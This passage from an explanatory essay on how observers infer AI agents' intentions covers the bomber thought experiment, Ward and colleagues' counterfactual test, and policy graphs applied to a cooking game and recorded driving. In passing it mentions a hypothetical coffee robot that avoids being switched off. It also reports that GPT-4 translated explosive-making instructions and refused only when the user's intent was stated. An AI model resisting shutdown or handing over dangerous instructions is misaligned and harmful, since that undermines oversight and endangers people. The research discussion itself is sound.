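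The priors matter as well. If only one pilot in a hundred aims to kill the children, seeing a day raid when the two raids are equally difficult raises the probability of that goal from 1 to 2 per cent. The pilot may also not know about the night raid. With equal priors and an even chance that the pilot knows, the probability that a pilot targeting the plant flies by day is 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5, and the posterior for killing the children falls from 67 to 57 per cent. A pilot may also choose the day raid for a reason not on the list, such as a dislike of flying in the dark.

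### If the outcome were secured anyway

The night raid is informative because it separates the two outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by separating outcomes differently. In its basic definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

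In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

The same is true of the bombers. Suppose Strategic Bomber assigns a value of 10 to the plant's destruction, −4 to the children's deaths and −2 to the flight. Terror Bomber assigns 10 to the deaths because of the terror they cause, 0 to the plant's destruction and −2 to the flight.

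| | Strategic Bomber | Terror Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the raid | 4 | 8 |
| Stays at home, and the children die anyway | −4 | 10 |
| Stays at home, and the plant is destroyed anyway | 10 | 0 |

Strategic Bomber would stay at home if somebody else destroyed the plant, but not if somebody else killed the children. The reverse is true of Terror Bomber. The definition therefore agrees with Bratman, even though Terror Bomber wants the deaths only as a means. Ward and colleagues deliberately count necessary means as intended. To fetch coffee, for example, a robot may have to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off, and under their definition it intends all three.

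The test also identifies the cook's steam as a side effect, which the planner-based recognisers failed to do. The cook would still make the spaghetti if the kitchen were going to be steamy anyway, but could stop if a neighbour were bringing the spaghetti.

Agents sometimes need several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she wouldn't give for just one of these benefits. The full definition therefore uses sets of outcomes. A set qualifies if guaranteeing all its members would make another choice at least as good, and guaranteeing only some of them would not. Alice also gets a newsletter for donating, but it isn't in the set because guaranteeing it would make no difference. The definition also excludes cases in which the outcome would have occurred whatever the agent did.

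These calculations require the agent's beliefs and values, which an observer seldom knows. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that both versions give the same result if the agent always acts optimally, even after such interventions, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

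Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent had trained with coins in many places, and it stopped heading for the far right when there was a coin in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that the full definition requires checking every possible set of outcomes, which is infeasible.

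They also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but carried on when the user said "apple", so by the behavioural definition it intended to make the user say "banana".

The result was less clear when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. If the first explanation is right, GPT-4 had no such intention and the test gave the wrong answer.

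The same thing could happen with the bombers. If headquarters tells Strategic Bomber that the school has already been destroyed, he may conclude that the plant next door was destroyed too, and turn back. An observer would then wrongly infer that he had intended to kill the children. To avoid this, the observer has to guarantee one outcome without changing what the agent believes about the others.

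### When the pilots believe the same things

Di Nucci objects that the usual story leaves the pilots' beliefs unclear. Perhaps both believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy. In that case they share the same beliefs and goal, so it is hard to see why their intentions would differ. Di Nucci adds that Terror Bomber's decision to rely on the worse of two effective means could explain any moral difference without the doctrine of double effect. If the pilots' beliefs differ, however, Strategic Bomber might have acted as Terror Bomber did if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs.

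Di Nucci is criticizing the moral doctrine, but the case with identical beliefs also matters for recognition. Under Ward and colleagues' subjective definition, two pilots with the same beliefs, values, options and choices must have the same intentions. If either outcome alone would weaken the enemy enough, each pilot could stay at home once either was guaranteed, so both pilots intend both outcomes.

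Bratman can give a different answer, because *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) argues against reducing intention to desire and belief. Two people with the same desires and beliefs can therefore settle on different means. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) also treats intention as an attitude in its own right, whereas Cohen and Levesque define it in terms of belief and choice. If Bratman is right, an observer who knew everything a pilot believed and wanted might still not know what the pilot intended.

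### What "a different level of abstraction" could mean

The two bombers help us judge the claim by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues that has come up throughout these cases. Discussing mirroring and Tambe and Rosenbloom's simulated pilot, they object that such approaches require prior knowledge of tasks or planning domains and are still at a different level of abstraction from intentions. They don't elaborate on this, and it could mean at least three things.

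The claim that a plan does not settle an intention may mean that plans are more fine-grained than intentions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues value intentions partly because they make explanations shorter. In their example, an agent moves up to get a sponge, and "because I wanted to clean something" explains more of its behaviour than wanting the sponge does. But a task hierarchy can contain both levels. The simulated pilot's model of its opponent runs from a single turn up to "intercept" and "execute mission", and it could have included a level above that. Mirroring returns a place, not the reason for going there, but whoever writes the list of goals could describe them more broadly. If the problem is that plans are too fine-grained, a better list of goals would solve it.

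The claim may instead mean that intentions are a different kind of thing from plans. This fits Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' own definition of an intention, which follows Cohen and Levesque, as an active, persistent goal that an agent has chosen and committed to. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two. It defines an intention as a mental state that fulfils a desire and specifies a plan, and a plan as an ordered sequence of tasks. In the bomber example, an observer can know the whole sequence and still not know which outcome the pilot is committed to. The planner-based methods have difficulty with side effects for the same reason.

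On this reading the claim is largely correct about the two methods, though "level of abstraction" is an odd name for the difference. The claim doesn't hold for every method that starts from known actions. SPIRIT uses a description of the actions in a mail system, but it infers a set of beliefs and intentions. Konolige and Pollack's *Ascribing Plans to Agents* also treats plan recognition as ascribing beliefs and intentions. The observer weighs arguments for competing ascriptions and may later withdraw a conclusion. A method can also drop the plan library and still return something other than a commitment. *Intention-aware policy graphs* measures an intention by the probability that the agent will fulfil a desire.

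Finally, the problem may be that the observer depends on tasks that somebody else has supplied. A recogniser given the list "destroy the plant" and "test the defences" can't return "kill the children", just as earlier recognisers couldn't return "dye wool". This limitation is serious, but it doesn't put the answers at a different level. Jason's log depends on the agent's own plan library, which somebody also had to write. Even in Ward and colleagues' test, the observer has to decide which outcomes to secure. This reading also fits Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' wording least well, because they seem to complain separately about prior knowledge and abstraction.

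### Two reasons to doubt the gap

Bratman's vocabulary seems to count against the claim that a plan does not settle an intention. He has called plans "intentions writ large", according to Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of one of his later books. In the abstract of a lecture on Lund University's page *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), plans also pose problems about means and filter the solutions, which are two of the roles he gave to intentions. If an intention is a small plan, a method that finds the plan has also found the intention.

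But Bratman's remark applies only to plans in Pollack's second sense, the plans that people have and are committed to, and the bombers' plans differ in that sense. A recipe that a planner computes isn't an intention, because nobody has to be committed to it. Recognisers mostly return a goal or a recipe, so the remark doesn't show that their output settles what the agent intends.

Daniel Dennett's deeper objection is that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system reliably predicts what it does, nothing more is needed for those attributions to be true. An observer takes what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* by explaining and predicting a system's behaviour as that of a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In an everyday example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party, so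 you can predict that he will stay away. On Dennett's view, a recogniser whose answers predict an agent's behaviour well is already describing its intentions.

The bombers still differ. Both descriptions predict the same day raid but make different predictions about the leaflets, the siren and the night raid, so it is useful to know which is right. Dennett's view raises the standard for recognisers, which usually get credit for naming the right goal after one series of actions. To show that "kill the children" is a better description than "destroy the plant", an observer would have to test predictions in situations where the two pilots would act differently.

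Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, also avoid relying on hidden mental states. They propose five measures of how intentional an action is, based only on the agent's actions and surroundings. One measures how far past actions predict the next one. Another is high when an agent does something that its surroundings made less likely, such as walking on to work past a banknote on the pavement. The measures do little to identify the agent's goal, so the two bombers would score the same if their pilots had the same past actions and surroundings.

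Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are closer to Dennett than their claim suggests. They write that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that people attribute these to them to understand and predict them. For such systems, it is hard to maintain that an intention is a different kind of thing from a recogniser's answer, because they contain no commitment for the recogniser to miss. The answer could still be less useful than an intention. For example, "destroy the plant" might correctly predict the raid but not what the agent would do once the school was empty.

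## Measuring intention without the plan: policy graphs in a cooking game

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues claimed that plan-based methods work at a different level of abstraction from intentions, and several of them later helped build an alternative that uses no plans. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) watch an agent many times and count what it does in each kind of situation. From these counts they calculate the probability that the agent will bring about an outcome the observer thinks it may want, and they call this probability the agent's intention. The observer doesn't need a plan library, a planning domain or access to the agent's program.

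### Counting what the agent does

The observer first reduces the agent's surroundings to a manageable number of *states*, each described by a few facts, such as "the cook is holding soup". The rest is counting. If the agent was in a state 200 times and moved left 50 times, the probability of moving left there is 0.25. The recordings also give the probability of each next state after each action. The result is a *policy graph*, a network of states joined by actions, each with its probability. (A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions.)

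The graph contains no goals, so a person has to propose them. Each proposed *desire* is a set of states plus an action. For serving soup, the states are those in which the cook holds soup and faces the serving hatch, and the action is handing it over. The intention to fulfil desire *d* from state *s* is

I_d(*s*) = Σ P(path) × P(*a*_d | last state of the path),

where the sum covers every path from *s* to one of the desire's states, and *a*_d is the desire's action.

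Suppose a cook has just picked up some soup. In 60 per cent of runs the cook goes straight to the hatch, and a cook at the hatch hands the soup over 90 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent a second cook gets in the way, and only a quarter of these runs reach the hatch. If a failed run never gets another chance, the intention to serve is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63.

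At the hatch the intention is 0.9, and behind the second cook it is 0.225.

The program works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire. Because agents can return to earlier states, there may be infinitely many paths, so the program drops any path whose contribution is below a cutoff. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, a longer version of the work, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) usually set the cutoff at 0.0001.

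With this cutoff, the number is closer to the chance that the agent will fulfil the desire soon, although the formula has no time limit. A cook who never stops working will eventually serve another soup from almost any state, so the exact probability would often be close to 1. But if every step had two equally likely outcomes, the cutoff would remove all paths longer than 13 steps.

### How sceptical the observer is

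An observer who treated a value of 0.05 as an intention would nearly always be wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore ignore values below a *commitment threshold*. The observer chooses this threshold, so it reflects their scepticism rather than the agent's commitment, despite its name.

Raising the threshold improves one measure and worsens another. The *attributed intention probability* is the share of the time that the agent spends in states at or above the threshold, where the observer has an intention to offer as an explanation. The *expected intention* is the average value in those states. Suppose the cook spends 40 per cent of the time having just picked up soup, 30 per cent at the hatch and 30 per cent behind the second cook:

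| Threshold | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.90 |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the two measures to estimate how interpretable the behaviour is and how reliable the explanations are. But the expected intention is weak evidence of reliability. It averages only values that passed the threshold, so it can't fall below it, and it comes from the same recordings as the graph. A stronger test would be to count how often the agent fulfilled the attributed intentions in new recordings.

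### Two cooks making soup

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a video game that researchers have adapted to study cooperation. Two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it, which is the only step that earns points.

They used two kitchens. In the cramped one, the agents easily get in each other's way. In the divided one, the agent on the left has to pass onions and dishes over a counter to the agent on the right, who has the pots and the hatch. One pair of agents had learned the game together by reinforcement learning. In another pair, one agent imitated recorded human play and the other had learned to work with it. A third pair included an agent that acted at random. Their average scores were:

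| | Cramped kitchen | Divided kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 388 | 395 |
| Human imitator and its partner | 251 | 108 |
| Random agent and a trained partner | 22 | 8 |

The graphs came from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. Each state recorded what the agent was holding, how full the pots were, which move would bring the agent closer to each item, and the other agent's position and what it was holding. The researchers proposed three desires: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot already in use, and serving soup. The threshold was 0.5.

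The choice of facts used to describe each state matters a great deal. In 2024 the researchers checked their graphs by replacing the original agent with a program that chose actions using the graph's probabilities. In the divided kitchen, the program that replaced the imitator's partner earned nothing when the states left out the other agent's position, but did as well as the original when they included it.

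In the cramped kitchen, the intentions showed that both trained pairs had divided the work, with one agent mostly cooking and the other mostly serving. An observer could learn this without knowing how the agents had been trained or which actions earned points.

In one state, the imitator's partner is holding a dish in front of a finished pot, and its intention to serve is 0.505, barely above the threshold. When asked why the agent would use the dish on the pot, the program answers that doing so raises the intention to serve by 0.08 on average. Its answer to how the agent would serve is the most promising path: collect the soup, move right, move down and hand it over.

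The researchers looked further into the graph to find out why the intention was so low. The imitator is standing near the dishes and may be picking one up. If its partner takes the soup first, the imitator often gets stuck holding a dish and stops cooking. The partner therefore leaves the soup to the imitator 49.5 per cent of the time. A recogniser that returned only "serve soup" would not have revealed this useful information about how the two agents work together.

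The same agent did much worse in the divided kitchen, where it spent 80 per cent of its time waiting for onions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that an agent can't behave intentionally while it has no means of fulfilling a desire. That follows from their definition, but people don't normally talk about intentions that way. A cook who waits beside an empty pot for onions can still intend to make soup, and can have a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense.

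The random agent shows the opposite problem, because the method attributed an intention to it although its choices had nothing to do with soup. In the 2024 results for the cramped kitchen, the agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in states that passed the threshold, but its expected intention in those states was high because its random actions eventually fulfilled a desire.

A stretch of the game without any intention can also mean that the observer's list of desires is too short. In the divided kitchen, the agents on the left scored nothing because they couldn't reach the pots or the hatch, and "pass an onion over the counter" wasn't on the list. The 2024 paper recommends reviewing such stretches and adding desires where needed. In one episode, the imitator's partner had no intention above the threshold for about 80 steps. Both pots held finished soup and the partner needed a dish,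 but the imitator kept putting onions on the counter. Later the partner got a dish and collected the soup, then stood by the hatch trying to pick up an onion. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never seen an onion there while holding soup.

### Real drivers

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset. People were driving the car, although the researchers call it autonomous. They described each state with 11 facts, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead, and wrote a list of safe and unsafe desires.

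With a threshold of 0.5, the driver had at least one intention 75.7 per cent of the time, and the expected intention was 92.0 per cent. The first figure probably comes mostly from lane keeping, because the other desires rarely passed the threshold. A driver fulfils the desire to keep in lane by going straight, accelerating or braking while the car is moving along its lane with no turn coming up, which is hard to avoid on a straight road. Broad desires like this score well because many actions fulfil them, so a high score doesn't show that the observer has found the driver's purpose.

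Some labels also go beyond the evidence. "Ignore stop sign" passed the threshold 3.2 per cent of the time, with an expected intention of 90.2 per cent. A driver fulfils this desire by doing anything except braking or stopping while driving near a stop sign. That includes drivers who haven't noticed the sign and those who have but haven't started to brake. An investigator could use these figures to find places where cars didn't slow down, but not to identify drivers who meant to ignore the sign.

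The intention to let a pedestrian use a crossing passed the threshold only 1.0 per cent of the time, or in about 330 of the 33,200 recorded moments. Its expected intention, an average of probabilities from the graph, was 83.6 per cent. Montese and colleagues treat the remaining 16.4 per cent as cases in which the driver didn't slow down or stop, but this is an estimate, not a count of such drivers. The data didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed that every light was red.

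In one recording, another car cut in while the driver was changing lanes, and the driver braked. Anyone watching would say the driver wanted to avoid a crash, but that desire wasn't on the list. The program instead connected the braking to a lane change to the left, with a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognise that a desire was probably missing. The method also helped check the data. In the same recording, the intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre, and the researchers traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map.

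### What the agent wants and what it can do

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, identifies a problem behind several of these results, which is that the intention value mixes how much the agent wants an outcome with how feasible the outcome is. As a remedy, Montese proposes *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose all its actions to fulfil the desire. This measure is still in development.

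In the earlier example, the cook's intention to serve was 0.63. Suppose the second cook gets in the way 40 per cent of the time whatever the first cook does, but a patient cook could get past half the time. A cook who wanted only to serve would always hand over the soup at the hatch, so the potential intention is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The actual cook's 0.63 is 79 per cent of this. A cook alone in the kitchen might also have an intention of 0.63, but the potential intention would be 1, so that cook would be passing up more than a third of the chances to serve. For the cook without onions, both values would be low, so an observer wouldn't take the low intention as a sign that the cook didn't want to serve.

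A similar comparison already existed. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted to distinguish deliberate collisions from accidents. Their *intention-quotient* compares the agent's policy with the best and worst possible policies for reaching an outcome:

(P_agent − P_worst) / (P_best − P_worst).

The gap in the denominator is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the agent could influence the outcome. If a car on ice will crash with probability at least 0.95 whatever the driver does, the scope is at most 0.05, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues would draw no conclusion about intent. A policy graph, however, would give the crash an intention of at least 0.95.

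Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that the investigator has a full model of the environment and the agent's policy. A policy graph needs only recordings, but this limits how well it can calculate potential intention. If the cook has never tried going round the other side of the counter, the graph has no data about where that leads. The calculated potential intention could then be too low, making the cook seem to be doing everything possible. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest running a program in the environment to try such actions, which is easier in a game than on a road.

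Neither measure captures commitment over time. A policy graph models the agent's next action as depending only on its present state. If two cooks at the finished pot are in the same state, the graph assigns them the same intention, even if one has decided to serve the soup and the other has decided to leave it to a colleague. Pandžić and colleagues instead look for commitment in an agent's history, which should help predict its next action even when its surroundings don't.

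### The steam in the kitchen

The cook gives up the dish when handing over the soup, so an observer could propose a desire to get rid of a dish of soup, defined by the same states and action as the desire to serve. The two desires would have the same intention value in every state, at any threshold. Their potential intentions and intention-quotients would also be identical, since the best and worst policies for one are the best and worst for the other. An unavoidable side effect therefore scores as high as the aim, and the method can't distinguish between the two bombers on the same raid.

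The measures can fail to separate the aim from a side effect even when the agent could have avoided the side effect. Suppose a cook can boil spaghetti with the lid on or off with equal effort, and always leaves it off. Only an open pot makes the kitchen steamy. "Cooked spaghetti" and "steamy kitchen" then both have an intention and a potential intention of 1. Ramírez and Geffner's formula would at least separate them, because it would treat the open pot as some evidence that steam was the goal, as it treated the day raid as some evidence that the children's deaths were the goal.

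The policy graph does have the advantage of drawing on many occasions instead of a single plan. If the cook also makes spaghetti when the kitchen is already steamy, the recordings will show it, which is evidence that steam isn't the aim. The formula doesn't include such comparisons, so the observer has to think of them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues build comparisons into their method by testing the agent's policy in altered versions of the event. After a collision, for example, they might ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible sooner.

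### The ladder of intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and other colleagues have also proposed the *ladder of intentions*, a framework for sorting the possible causes of an agent's action. Montese describes each level as a cause of the one below. The kitchen examples in this table are invented.

| Level | In the kitchen | What an observer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | feeding the guests matters more than finishing early | why does the agent have these priorities? |
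| Desires and intentions | make spaghetti | why did the agent form this intention? |
| Plan or policy | fill the pot, light the hob, boil the water | why is the agent following this plan? |
| Action | fill the pot | why did the agent do this? |

The designer's intentions are at the top, above the agent's priorities. At each level, the observer can also ask which beliefs led the agent to think one thing would help achieve another, such as the belief that spaghetti needs boiling water.

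The framework is meant to cover agents with very different programs. A planning domain may state that moving up changes the agent's position by one square, while a reinforcement learner may have learned that moving up from a certain square has a value of 0.7. Both describe what an action leads to, so they belong on the same level. Researchers could then ask both agents the same questions and compare the answers.

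The ladder clarifies the claim about levels of abstraction by placing plans and policies below the goals and priorities they serve. But the desires in the cooking game are no more abstract than the goals that many recognisers infer. For example, "put an onion in the pot" is a small step towards serving soup. A policy graph can describe behaviour in terms of desires only because a person has written those desires down, just as a recogniser depends on its list of candidate goals.

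Montese also wants to infer priorities. In the recording of the braking driver, an ideal explanation would be that the driver wanted both to change lanes and to stay safe, and put safety first when the other car cut in. Such explanations would require a method Montese had not yet built, one that recognises several intentions at once and works out whether they help each other, conflict or have no effect on each other.

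Montese also questions whether reliable explanations will always be possible for agents that contain language models, because these models learn to predict text instead of learning what it means. That is a weak objection to policy graphs, which use only the agent's behaviour, whatever produces it. The agent's state may be harder to describe, though, because a language model's next action can depend on everything it has read so far. A graph built from a few simple facts would leave most of that out.
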